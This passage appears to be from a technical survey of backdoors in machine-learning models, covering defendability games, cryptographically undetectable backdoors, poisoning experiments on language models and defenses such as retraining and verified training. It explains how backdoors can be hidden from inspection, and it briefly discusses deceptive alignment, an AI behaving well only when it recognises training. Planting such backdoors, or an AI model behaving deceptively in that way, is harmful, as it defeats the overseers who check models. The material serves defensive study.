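2. Chance draws the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give x* a different label from f, but it may differ from f on at most a share ε of random inputs.
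4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with x*.
5. The defender accepts the input as ordinary or rejects it as the trigger.

The defender gets a full description of the function and can draw any number of random inputs, each labeled by that function. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

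In the bank's case, the contractor has already built the model honestly when a random applicant offers a bribe. The contractor then alters the model to reverse its decision on that applicant and hardly anyone else.

### Why chance has to choose the trigger

Christiano and colleagues explain the order of moves with a simple class of functions, each of which gives the label 1 to exactly one input and 0 to all others. The class has VC dimension 1. If inputs are 20 bits long, there are about a million of them, and we can assume they are equally likely.

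Under the rules above, the defender wins almost every time. The original function almost certainly gives x* the label 0, so the backdoored function must give it the label 1. An ordinary random input gets the label 1 only once in a million draws. The defender can therefore reject any input labeled 1 and accept the rest.

Now suppose the attacker may choose f after seeing x*. They choose the function that gives x* the label 1 as the original, and a function that gives the label 1 to some other random input as the backdoored one. In effect, the attacker removes an existing backdoor instead of adding one. The two functions differ on only two inputs in a million. Whichever function the coin selects, the defender receives a random function from the class and an unrelated input with the label 0, so no method can do better than guessing.

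### Predicting the original label

With unlimited computing time, the best confidence the defender can reach is either one half or 1 minus a quantity of order dε, whichever is larger, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The full proof shows that some method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε and that no method can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these values are above one half.

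The defender tries to predict the label that the original function would have given the input. If the prediction differs from the label that the received function gives, the input is probably the trigger. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01%, the method works like this:

1. Draw 2,000 random inputs and label them with the received function.
2. Use the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which also appeared in the voting defense against targeted poisoning, to predict the label of the test input from these examples.
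3. Repeat both steps 2,000 times with new random inputs.
4. Reject the test input if more than half of the predictions differ from the received function's label.

If the defender received the original function, each prediction is wrong with probability at most d/2,001, or about 0.5%. By Markov's inequality, the chance that more than half of the predictions are wrong is at most 1%.

If the defender received the backdoored function, a prediction of the original label can fail in two ways. First, its sample may contain an input on which the two functions differ. The probability of this is at most 2,000 × 0.01% = 20% and the samples are independent, so by Hoeffding's inequality it happens in a quarter or more of them with probability at most e^(−2,000/200), or about 0.005%. Second, the prediction may be wrong even when every label in its sample matches the original function. This again has an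 average probability of at most 0.5%, so it affects a quarter or more of the predictions with probability at most 2%. If each problem affects fewer than a quarter of the predictions, fewer than half are wrong and the defender rejects the trigger.

The average of the two failure rates is about 1.5%, or 15dε. The 0.5% in the backdoored case is an average over random triggers, and it applies because the attacker fixed f before x* was drawn at random. If the attacker could choose x*, they could pick an input for which the prediction algorithm usually fails.

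The same kind of source that gives the lower bound for targeted poisoning also limits any defender here, this time with d − 1 rare inputs of probability ε each. The attacker picks their original labels at random. If the randomly drawn trigger is one of these inputs, the attacker reverses its label and leaves the others alone. The labels are still random, so the defender can only guess. The rare inputs have a total probability of (d − 1)ε, and the defender loses half the time when one of them is drawn. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01%, this limits the confidence to 99.955%.

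In real use, nearly all inputs are ordinary, so false alarms matter more than they do in the game. In this example, the proof allows the method to reject up to 1% of ordinary inputs. A filter that handles ten million messages a day could therefore raise about 100,000 false alarms a day.

### The same vote with a different budget

This argument adapts the one Hanneke and colleagues used to prove a targeted error bound of order dη for poisoned data. The constants are also close. With d = 10, a poisoned fraction η of 0.1% gives an error bound of 16%, and a changed share ε of 0.1% gives a failure bound of 15%.

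However, η counts the training examples that the attacker changed, while ε measures how often the finished function gives a changed answer. The contractor may change the weights without poisoning any data, in which case η is zero. A model trained on 500 poisoned images might give a changed answer on one photograph or on every fire engine.

The voting procedure also differs. A defender with a poisoned training set has to divide a fixed number of examples among the voters. In the game, the defender can generate new examples by running the function, so they can have as many voters as they want.

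But those examples contain only the received function's own answers. The defender has no training set, no examples with labels known to be correct and no copy of the original function, so they cannot retrain the model on clean data or measure its accuracy. If the original function already treated some applicants unfairly, the predictions will tend to reproduce that treatment, and the method will not flag it. The defender still has the model, a supply of ordinary inputs and the input that might be the trigger.

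Christiano and colleagues also describe a method that does not need to learn from samples. The defender draws one function h from the class with probability proportional to

P(h) · exp(−|h − f′|/ε),

where f′ is the received function, |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which the two differ, and P is a suitable set of starting weights. The defender rejects the test input if h and f′ give it different labels. Replacing f with f* changes the probability of any h by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, so the trigger has little influence on the draw. Chornomaz and colleagues' learner for noisy labels relies on a similar weighting.

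The failure probability is of order dε · log(1/(dε)), which is slightly worse than for the vote, but the defender needs only one draw and could approximate it by making small random changes to the model's parameters. Christiano and colleagues consider this approach more promising for real backdoors, though the approximation is unproven.

### Defense in polynomial time

The one-inclusion graph algorithm can take exponential time. A class is efficiently defendable if some method runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ and wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is below 1/p, where p is a fixed polynomial in n and 1/δ.

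Every class that an algorithm can PAC-learn in polynomial time is efficiently defendable. The defender uses that algorithm to make the predictions and takes the same vote. For 99% confidence, the proof uses 922 votes from models with about 0.17% error. The limit on ε ensures that most samples contain no changed input, even though each must be large enough for the learner.

The converse is false. Consider a class of 2^n functions whose labels come from independent coin tosses, with all inputs equally likely. With very high probability, any two of the functions differ on about half of the inputs, so the attacker cannot find a backdoored function close enough to the original. A defender who accepts everything therefore wins, even though no efficient algorithm can learn the class.

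Defense is trivial in this class because the attacker has no valid move. Christiano and colleagues therefore extend the class so that each function may have an exception for one input, stated explicitly in the function's description. The attacker can now plant a backdoor, but the defender can detect it by checking whether the test input is the exception. The extended class is still infeasible to learn.

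These functions need either an enormous lookup table or access to a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions would also work. They know of no natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, but they suggest Boolean circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

Efficient defense is impossible for general polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation is an efficient way to rewrite circuits so that if two circuits behave identically, no efficient algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart.

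The original function in this attack is an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a secret key. After seeing x*, the attacker "punctures" the key. The punctured key gives the correct label for every input except x*, and the correct label for x* looks like a random bit to anyone who has only this key. The attacker builds a circuit from the punctured key, stores the wrong label for x* in it, and obfuscates the result.

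A third circuit, which uses the punctured key but stores the correct label for x*, shows why the defender cannot detect this. It behaves exactly like the original, so the obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The third circuit differs from the backdoored one only in the stored label, and no efficient algorithm with the punctured key can tell whether that label is correct. The original and backdoored circuits are therefore indistinguishable too, and the defender can hardly do better than guess.

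The defender's only obstacle here is computing time. With 100 input bits, the attacker changes one input in 2^100. Even if the class had a VC dimension of a million, a defender with unlimited time would fail with probability about 10^−23. A defender who had the original key could also detect the trigger immediately by computing its correct label.

### Checking the depth of a decision tree

The defender can sometimes do better by looking at how a function computes its output. Each path through a decision tree ends at a leaf, which holds the label. If all inputs are equally likely and the path to a leaf tests k different bits, a fraction 2^−k of the inputs reaches that leaf.

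For trees with at most s leaves, the defender follows the test input to its leaf and rejects the input if that leaf's share of inputs is at most δ/s. With s = 100 and δ = 1%, the cutoff is 0.01%, so the defender rejects inputs whose path tests 14 or more different bits. The proof requires ε to be below δ²/s², which is one in 100 million in this example.

This causes few false alarms. The original tree has at most 100 leaves, and each leaf below the cutoff receives at most 0.01% of inputs, so together these leaves receive at most 1%.

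The trigger is a random input too, so with probability at least 99% its path in the original tree tests at most 13 bits. Any input that matches the trigger on every bit tested along its paths in the two trees reaches the same leaves as the trigger, so the original and backdoored trees disagree on all such inputs. If the path in the backdoored tree also tested at most 13 bits, these would make up at least 2^−26 of all inputs, or about 1.5 in 100 million. That exceeds ε, so the path in the backdoored tree must test at least 14 bits, and the defender rejects the trigger.

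This method takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no random examples. The learning approach is much slower, though it would also work in polynomial time here, because the defender can run the tree on any inputs they choose and efficient algorithms can learn trees from the outputs. The depth check relies on inputs being uniformly distributed, since otherwise the share of inputs that reach a leaf may have little to do with the number of bits tested.

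Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it uses the structure of the function. A similar check for Boolean formulas might look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. The formula agrees with "the last two bits are both 1" on every input except one, where all bits but the last are 1. Yet every gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least one time in eight. The rare condition would be easy to see in an equivalent formula, so a defense might have to rewrite the formula first.

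### How realistic the random trigger and the small ε are

A real attacker would usually choose the trigger. The spam watermark easily satisfies the limit on ε, but a watermarked message is not a random draw from ordinary mail, so the theorem does not guarantee that the defender will recognize it.

The vote may still work if the defender trains linear filters on ordinary mail labeled by the suspect filter. If the learner gives unused features a weight of zero, the new filters will ignore the watermark and classify the message as spam, disagreeing with the suspect filter. They might not do so if the learner gives unused features arbitrary weights.

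*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a related game in which the attacker chooses specific inputs, but the distribution is fixed. Choosing the inputs helps the attacker, while the fixed distribution restricts them, so neither game's results carry over directly to the other.

The limit on ε is also strict for large models. For a network with a VC dimension of 50,000, the guarantee is better than guessing only if the attacker changes fewer than one input in 1.5 million. If the attacker changes one in 50,000, no method can guarantee anything better than guessing for the worst distribution. Ordinary testing may miss backdoors with rates between these two. For example, a backdoor that changes one answer in 200,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing in a test on 50,000 random, correctly labeled images.

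As with poisoned data, the vote works better if networks learn from fewer examples than their VC dimension implies. Suppose networks trained on 2,000 images labeled by the original model agree with it on 95% of new images. Then, for ε = 0.01% and enough votes, the same proof limits false alarms to 10% and missed triggers to about 20%.

Christiano and colleagues study the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well when it recognizes its training environment and badly elsewhere. Ordinary training takes the attacker's place. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that a small ε is reasonable here because training would tend to remove frequent bad behavior. The random trigger is much less realistic, since the system's own reasoning would determine when it misbehaves. Training new models and having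 them vote could also reproduce the problem.

### Later work on repair and on poisoned labels

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, try to repair the model's answers without detecting the trigger. Their defender can run the suspect model but does not need its weights. For functions that are close to linear or to low-degree polynomials, the defender can efficiently compute a replacement label that is accurate on average.

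The impossibility result for circuits assumes the attacker can write the function directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines attackers who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Suppose a secret rule determines which inputs are triggers, and training on labeled examples produces a model that follows this rule. A defender with an equally large set of labeled examples from the same distribution can run the same training procedure and recover the rule just as accurately. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned labels to plant a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

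Kaneko tested this by fine-tuning four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. Another rule multiplied the number in each position by a secret weight, added the results, and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. Under this rule, the accuracy of both sides' models stayed at about 50%, although the attacker's models had memorized many of their training examples.

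Half of the sequences in this experiment were triggers, so it does not test a rare trigger. The proof also assumes that the defender has representative examples correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers, which may be very hard to get. In another test, Kaneko used an existing search method to find likely triggers and labeled them by observing the backdoored model. The triggers were texts that contained every string in a secret set. For sets of three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples as with correct labels. For sets of ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

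The result also excludes attackers who choose the poisoned inputs so that they carry information about the secret rule. A defender with the poisoned training set has examples of the trigger but may not know which training inputs contain it.

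## What the training data add to an inspection of the weights

Suppose the bank wants to check the contractor's model for a backdoor before using it. The bank can query the model, read every weight and go through the training data. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, all three together are not enough, because the contractor can hide the backdoor in the random numbers from which training starts.

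### A backdoor that no query can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a contractor who sells loan applicants a "profile-cleaning" service. The customer changes a few of the least significant bits of the requested amount, and the bank's model approves the loan. The contractor can use a secret key to turn any application into a very similar one that gets the opposite decision, so the backdoor works on every input and not just on one trigger.

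A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for defenders who can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it holds for defenders who have the model's full description.

Their simplest construction uses a checksum. It divides the numbers in an input into 100 groups and checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values. If the results match a secret list of 100 bits, the model skips its usual calculation and outputs the sign of one chosen number in the input. A given input matches a randomly chosen list with probability 2^−100, so testing will practically never set off the backdoor. Someone who knows the list can set it off by changing the signs of at most 101 numbers.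 But anyone who reads the model's code will find the list and can use it too.

A malicious contractor can solve this problem with a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The contractor puts only the public key into the model. The model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the contractor has encoded in the input. If one-way functions exist, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even if they have the code. The method works for any model.

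The code shows that the model checks signatures, which a loan model does not need to do. A bank that recognizes the check could run it on every application and reject those with valid signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the check in this version, so they prove only black-box undetectability for it.

### A hidden direction in the random features

Their white-box construction is for networks with one hidden layer of random features. Training draws the first layer's weights from a Gaussian distribution and never changes them. It then fits a linear classifier to the layer's outputs. For an input x, each output has the form

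cos(2π(g · x + b)),

where g is a random list of weights and b a random shift.

A cosine changes sign when its angle moves by half a turn. The contractor therefore picks a secret vector k and draws each feature's weights g so that g · k is close to one half plus some whole number. Adding k to any input then reverses the sign of every feature. The classifier's weighted sum changes sign too, which reverses the decision.

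In the direction of k, the weights cluster around evenly spaced values instead of spreading out smoothly. A defender who knew k could see this immediately. Finding it without k is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers rely on to resist even quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues say that the spectral filters would fail here, and that closely related problems are also provably hard for statistical-query algorithms, which use only averages.

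In the theorem, the detector sees the training data as well as the weights. The contractor runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Asking the contractor to reveal these numbers does not help either, because no efficient test can distinguish them from numbers generated honestly.

Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can recover this backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial changes than the key provides. So although the 2022 theorem proves that the contractor can hide this backdoor, the backdoor may not give the contractor any power that other attackers lack. A second construction, for one-layer networks with the more common ReLU activation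 function, relies on a different hardness assumption. Neither construction covers networks in which training adjusts every layer.

### Deep networks that even unlimited computing cannot distinguish

Bogdanov and colleagues extended white-box backdoors to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a random Gaussian matrix that reduces n input numbers to a smaller number m, and training leaves it unchanged.
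- The later layers stretch or shrink distances only by limited factors.
- The inputs consist of whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

The contractor picks a random list z of n numbers, each 1 or −1, and draws each row of the first layer from a Gaussian distribution restricted to rows whose dot product with z is almost zero. Adding z to any input therefore hardly changes the first layer's output, so the network gives nearly the same result with or without z.

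Honest networks of this kind also have such lists. Suppose the first layer reduces 100 numbers to 10. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible lists. The product of any one list with a random row is Gaussian with standard deviation 10, so it lies within 0.02 of zero with probability 0.16%. All ten products are that small with probability of about 10^−28. An honest matrix therefore has about 136 suitable lists on average, and the contractor's matrix differs mainly in that the contractor knows one of its lists.

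Suppose the first layer reduces n numbers to m, where m is large but much smaller than n. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored weights is then at most of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. For a reduction from a million numbers to 1,000, this is about 3%, or 8% with the logarithmic factor, ignoring constant factors. If half the models are backdoored and the distance is 8%, no detector that sees only the weights can be right more than 54% of the time, however much computing power it has. This part of the result needs no cryptographic assumption.

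The bound is nearly the best possible, because a simple test based on the sum of the squared weights comes close to it. The restriction on the rows removes almost all variation in the direction of z, which slightly lowers this sum. In the same example, the sum is about a billion and falls by about 1,000, while its standard deviation is about 45,000. If the bank used this test on the first layer, it would be right about 50.4% of the time.

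Bogdanov and colleagues state their bound for a defender who has the weights, but it also applies if the defender has the training data too. Honest and backdoored training use the same data and the same updates, and differ only in how they draw the first layer. Since that draw does not depend on the data, seeing the data cannot make the two cases easier to distinguish.

The proof that other people cannot do what the contractor can relies on cryptography. If the lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm that lacks z can find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close together as the contractor's. The contractor's advantage grows in proportion to 2^(n/m), divided by smaller factors that depend on m, n and the later layers.

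### Distant inputs with the same output

With this backdoor, adding z to an input changes the input clearly but leaves the output nearly the same. Profile cleaning does the reverse, giving similar inputs different outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. Their network turned each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar pictures. They added a scaled-up z to a picture of an ankle boot, and the changed picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than the embedding of another ankle boot was.

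An attacker might use such matches to deceive a system that compares embeddings. The harm is less obvious than with profile cleaning, because z is a random pattern. The altered picture looks like the original with noise, and users would often want a network to treat the two alike. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a benign use, in which the trainer reveals z to prove that they made the model.

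The demonstration does not test the theorem's guarantee of undetectability. Its first layer reduces 784 numbers to 256, for which √(m/n) is 57%. The factor 2^(n/m) is only about 8, too small to give the contractor any proven advantage. In another experiment, with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the best list found by three search algorithms left the first layer's output more than 100 million times larger than the planted list did. Matrices without a planted list almost never have a list as good as the planted one, so a defender with unlimited time could detect the backdoor by trying every list. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that no efficient test can detect it, but they have not proved this.

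The conditions also exclude most networks in use. A classifier with ten outputs usually has to compress its data after the first layer, which the second condition forbids. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues that covers some language models, but it requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits. They also cite Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) on backdoors in pretrained image classifiers that no efficient test can detect, again under a hardness assumption.

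Anyone judging a claim about undetectable backdoors needs to check which kind of backdoor the claim is about. *Backdoors in ML*, a set of lecture notes by Alam and Saalmann (2026), defines an undetectable backdoor as the ability to find a distant input with the same output, whereas the 2022 definition requires a nearby input with a different output.

### Where access to the data helps

In the white-box constructions that tamper with the first layer, every training example can be genuine and correctly labeled. A contractor who plants the backdoor by poisoning the data takes a greater risk, because the bank could find the poisoned examples. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that spectral filters would probably detect such attacks. These filters have since failed many times, which makes detection less certain, but access to the data can still help against poisoning. Defending against tampered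 random numbers requires control over how training starts.

### Training again with new random numbers

The most reliable remedy is to discard the contractor's weights, draw new initial weights and train on the data again. Nothing hidden in the old weights can then reach the new model. A network that meets the three conditions will still have lists that map distant inputs together, but the contractor will not know any of them.

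After the bank retrains the model, the contractor can influence it only through the data, provided that the bank trusts its own training program and source of random numbers. If the bank can justify a poison budget, it can use any of the earlier defenses, including voting certificates. It still needs new random numbers with these certificates, because if every voter shares a first layer from the contractor, one secret key may affect all the votes at once.

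Retraining takes the computing power that the bank hired the contractor to provide. Keeping the delivered weights and training them for a few more steps takes less computing power, but may leave the backdoor in place. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one that computes the same function and that gradient descent never changes. The new network has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor.

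The conversion adds redundancy so that a small change to any single weight has no effect on the output. Each entry of the gradient measures the effect of changing one weight, so every entry is zero and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. This holds for any loss function and any data, so gradient descent cannot repair such a network even with clean data.

A bank that reads the weights might notice the redundancy. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can also survive further training. For those backdoors, a bank with enough computing power can avoid the question by redrawing the first layer and retraining the rest from scratch.

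### Proof of honest training

If the bank cannot retrain the model, it can ask the contractor to prove that they trained it as agreed. Alam and Saalmann describe two cryptographic methods. In one, the contractor supplies a short proof that a stated computation produced the delivered weights. The bank can check the proof quickly, and the contractor need not reveal anything else about the computation. In the other, the bank and the contractor train the model jointly, using a protocol that keeps the bank's data private and prevents the contractor from departing from the agreed procedure.

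The proof has to cover the random numbers as well as the data and the updates. Otherwise, the contractor can draw a backdoored first layer, train honestly from there and prove truthfully that every update was correct. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to close this gap:

- the client supplies the random numbers;
- the trainer proves that they drew them correctly;
- several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

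In the third method, each server commits to a string of random bits before it sees the others'. The servers then reveal their strings and combine them so that each final bit is 1 if an odd number of servers have a 1 in that position. The result is random as long as at least one server's bits are random and independent of the others'.

Spot checks would take less computation than a full proof. The contractor could save the weights at 1,000 points during training, and the bank could rerun 50 of the intervals between them. If the contractor had cheated in a single interval, the bank would have a 5% chance of catching it. But if the contractor had tampered with the first layer before training, this check would never catch it, even if the bank reran all 1,000 intervals, because every update would be correct. To prevent this, the record has to begin with random numbers that the contractor could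 not choose.

Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing a full proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and Alam and Saalmann say that the size of current models makes efficiency a practical obstacle. The method also works best when the contractor provides only computing power. If the bank is also paying for expertise, the contractor may choose the network's design and the training procedure, so there is no agreed computation to verify. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open.

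Even a perfect proof shows only that the contractor followed the procedure on the stated data. Alam and Saalmann stress that cryptography cannot prevent a participant from supplying false data, so verified training does not protect against poisoning.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank can also try to correct the model's answers without knowing whether it has a backdoor. One way is randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of each application. If Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the noisy copies get the same answer, the smoothed model gives that answer to every input within a distance of

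σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, the distance is 0.64.

Smoothing disables backdoors that rely on small changes, but the bank has to know how large the changes could be. If an attacker flips 256 binary inputs, the Euclidean distance is 16. At p = 90%, σ would have to be at least 12.5 to cover it, and that much noise would drown out the application itself. Less noise would spoil an ordinary digital signature, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that the contractor can use an error-correcting code to make the signature survive it. A contractor can also corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near one particular input, and smoothing would then return the wrong answer there.

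In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues rely on the structure of the true function instead. Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, the slides for the same lecture, illustrates the idea with a calculator that occasionally gives wrong answers. To compute 595 + 1431 safely, the user picks a random number s and asks the calculator for 595 + s, 1431 − s and the sum of the two results. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. This works because the calculator is wrong only occasionally, so it must answer most of the random questions correctly even if it is wrong on the original one.

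The same trick works for polynomials. Suppose that the true function is a polynomial of degree 2 in 100 variables, that all arithmetic is modulo a prime number, and that the contractor's model is wrong on at most one input in nine. To find the correct value at an input x, the bank does the following:

1. Draw a random direction b, which defines a line through x.
2. Ask the model for its answers at x + b, x + 2b and x + 3b.
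3. Along this line, the true function is a polynomial of degree 2 in one variable. Its value at x is therefore three times the first answer, minus three times the second, plus the third.

Each of the three points is a uniformly random input, even though x is not. The chance that the model is wrong on any of them is at most 3 × 1/9, so the result is correct with probability at least 2/3. If the bank repeats this with 83 random lines, the majority result is correct with probability at least 99%. The contractor can make the model wrong at x, but making it wrong on most of the lines would exceed the one-in-nine error limit.

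The defender needs clean samples to check that the model is accurate enough. In principle, the defender could also use clean samples to learn the function from scratch, so Vafa's definition of a secure repair requires the repair to be much more efficient than relearning. Here, relearning requires finding 5,151 coefficients, while each line requires only three queries.

Goldwasser and colleagues adapt this method to linear functions and polynomials of real numbers, where evenly spaced points on a line would no longer have the right distribution. They also show how to remove all backdoors at once when the true labels are close to a Fourier-heavy function, which is roughly one that correlates strongly with some simple periodic patterns.

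No one knows whether photographs or language have enough structure for this kind of repair. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful version of the property that makes the calculator trick work.

### What each kind of access allows

The table below compares a defender's options. The game that Christiano and colleagues study appears under access to the weights, because the defender in it also sees the input that might be the trigger.

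| Access | What the defender can do | What the defender cannot do | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Repair answers if the truth is close to linear or polynomial | Find an input that sets off a signature backdoor | For repair, an accurate model and clean samples; for the limit, one-way functions |
| Weights | Recognize a rare, randomly chosen trigger if the model class is simple enough | Efficiently detect tampered random features | For the limit, hard lattice problems |
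| Weights and training data | Look for poison in the data | Detect the same tampered features, since the data are honest | The same hard lattice problems |
| Data and control of training | Discard everything hidden in supplied weights, and certify predictions against a stated amount of poison | Recover the truth with no limit on the poison | Trusted training program and random numbers; a justified poison budget |
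| Verified training record | Confirm that the stated data, procedure and random numbers produced the model | Show that the data are honest | A sound proof system; random numbers that the trainer did not choose |

For the deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, a defender who sees the weights, with or without the training data, has an advantage of at most order √(m/n), up to the logarithmic factor. This bound holds without any hardness assumption, however much computing the defender uses.

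### When the supplier wrote all the data

Retraining and verified records both leave the bank dependent on the training data. If the contractor also wrote the whole dataset, the poison budget r is the size of the dataset. That is 50,000 for a dataset of 50,000 images, while a unanimous vote of 250 models can certify a prediction against at most 125 additions or deletions. A verified record would then prove that the contractor had trained honestly on data that may be entirely poisoned. Searching the dataset for unusual examples is unlikely to help, because there may be no clean majority to compare them with, as in the main experiments of Draganov and colleagues.

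The bank can get a certificate only if most of its data comes from sources the contractor does not control. If the contractor supplied only 100 of the 50,000 images and could not influence the rest, r would be 100. A vote of 250 models could then certify a prediction against the addition of those images if the winning label led by more than 200 votes.
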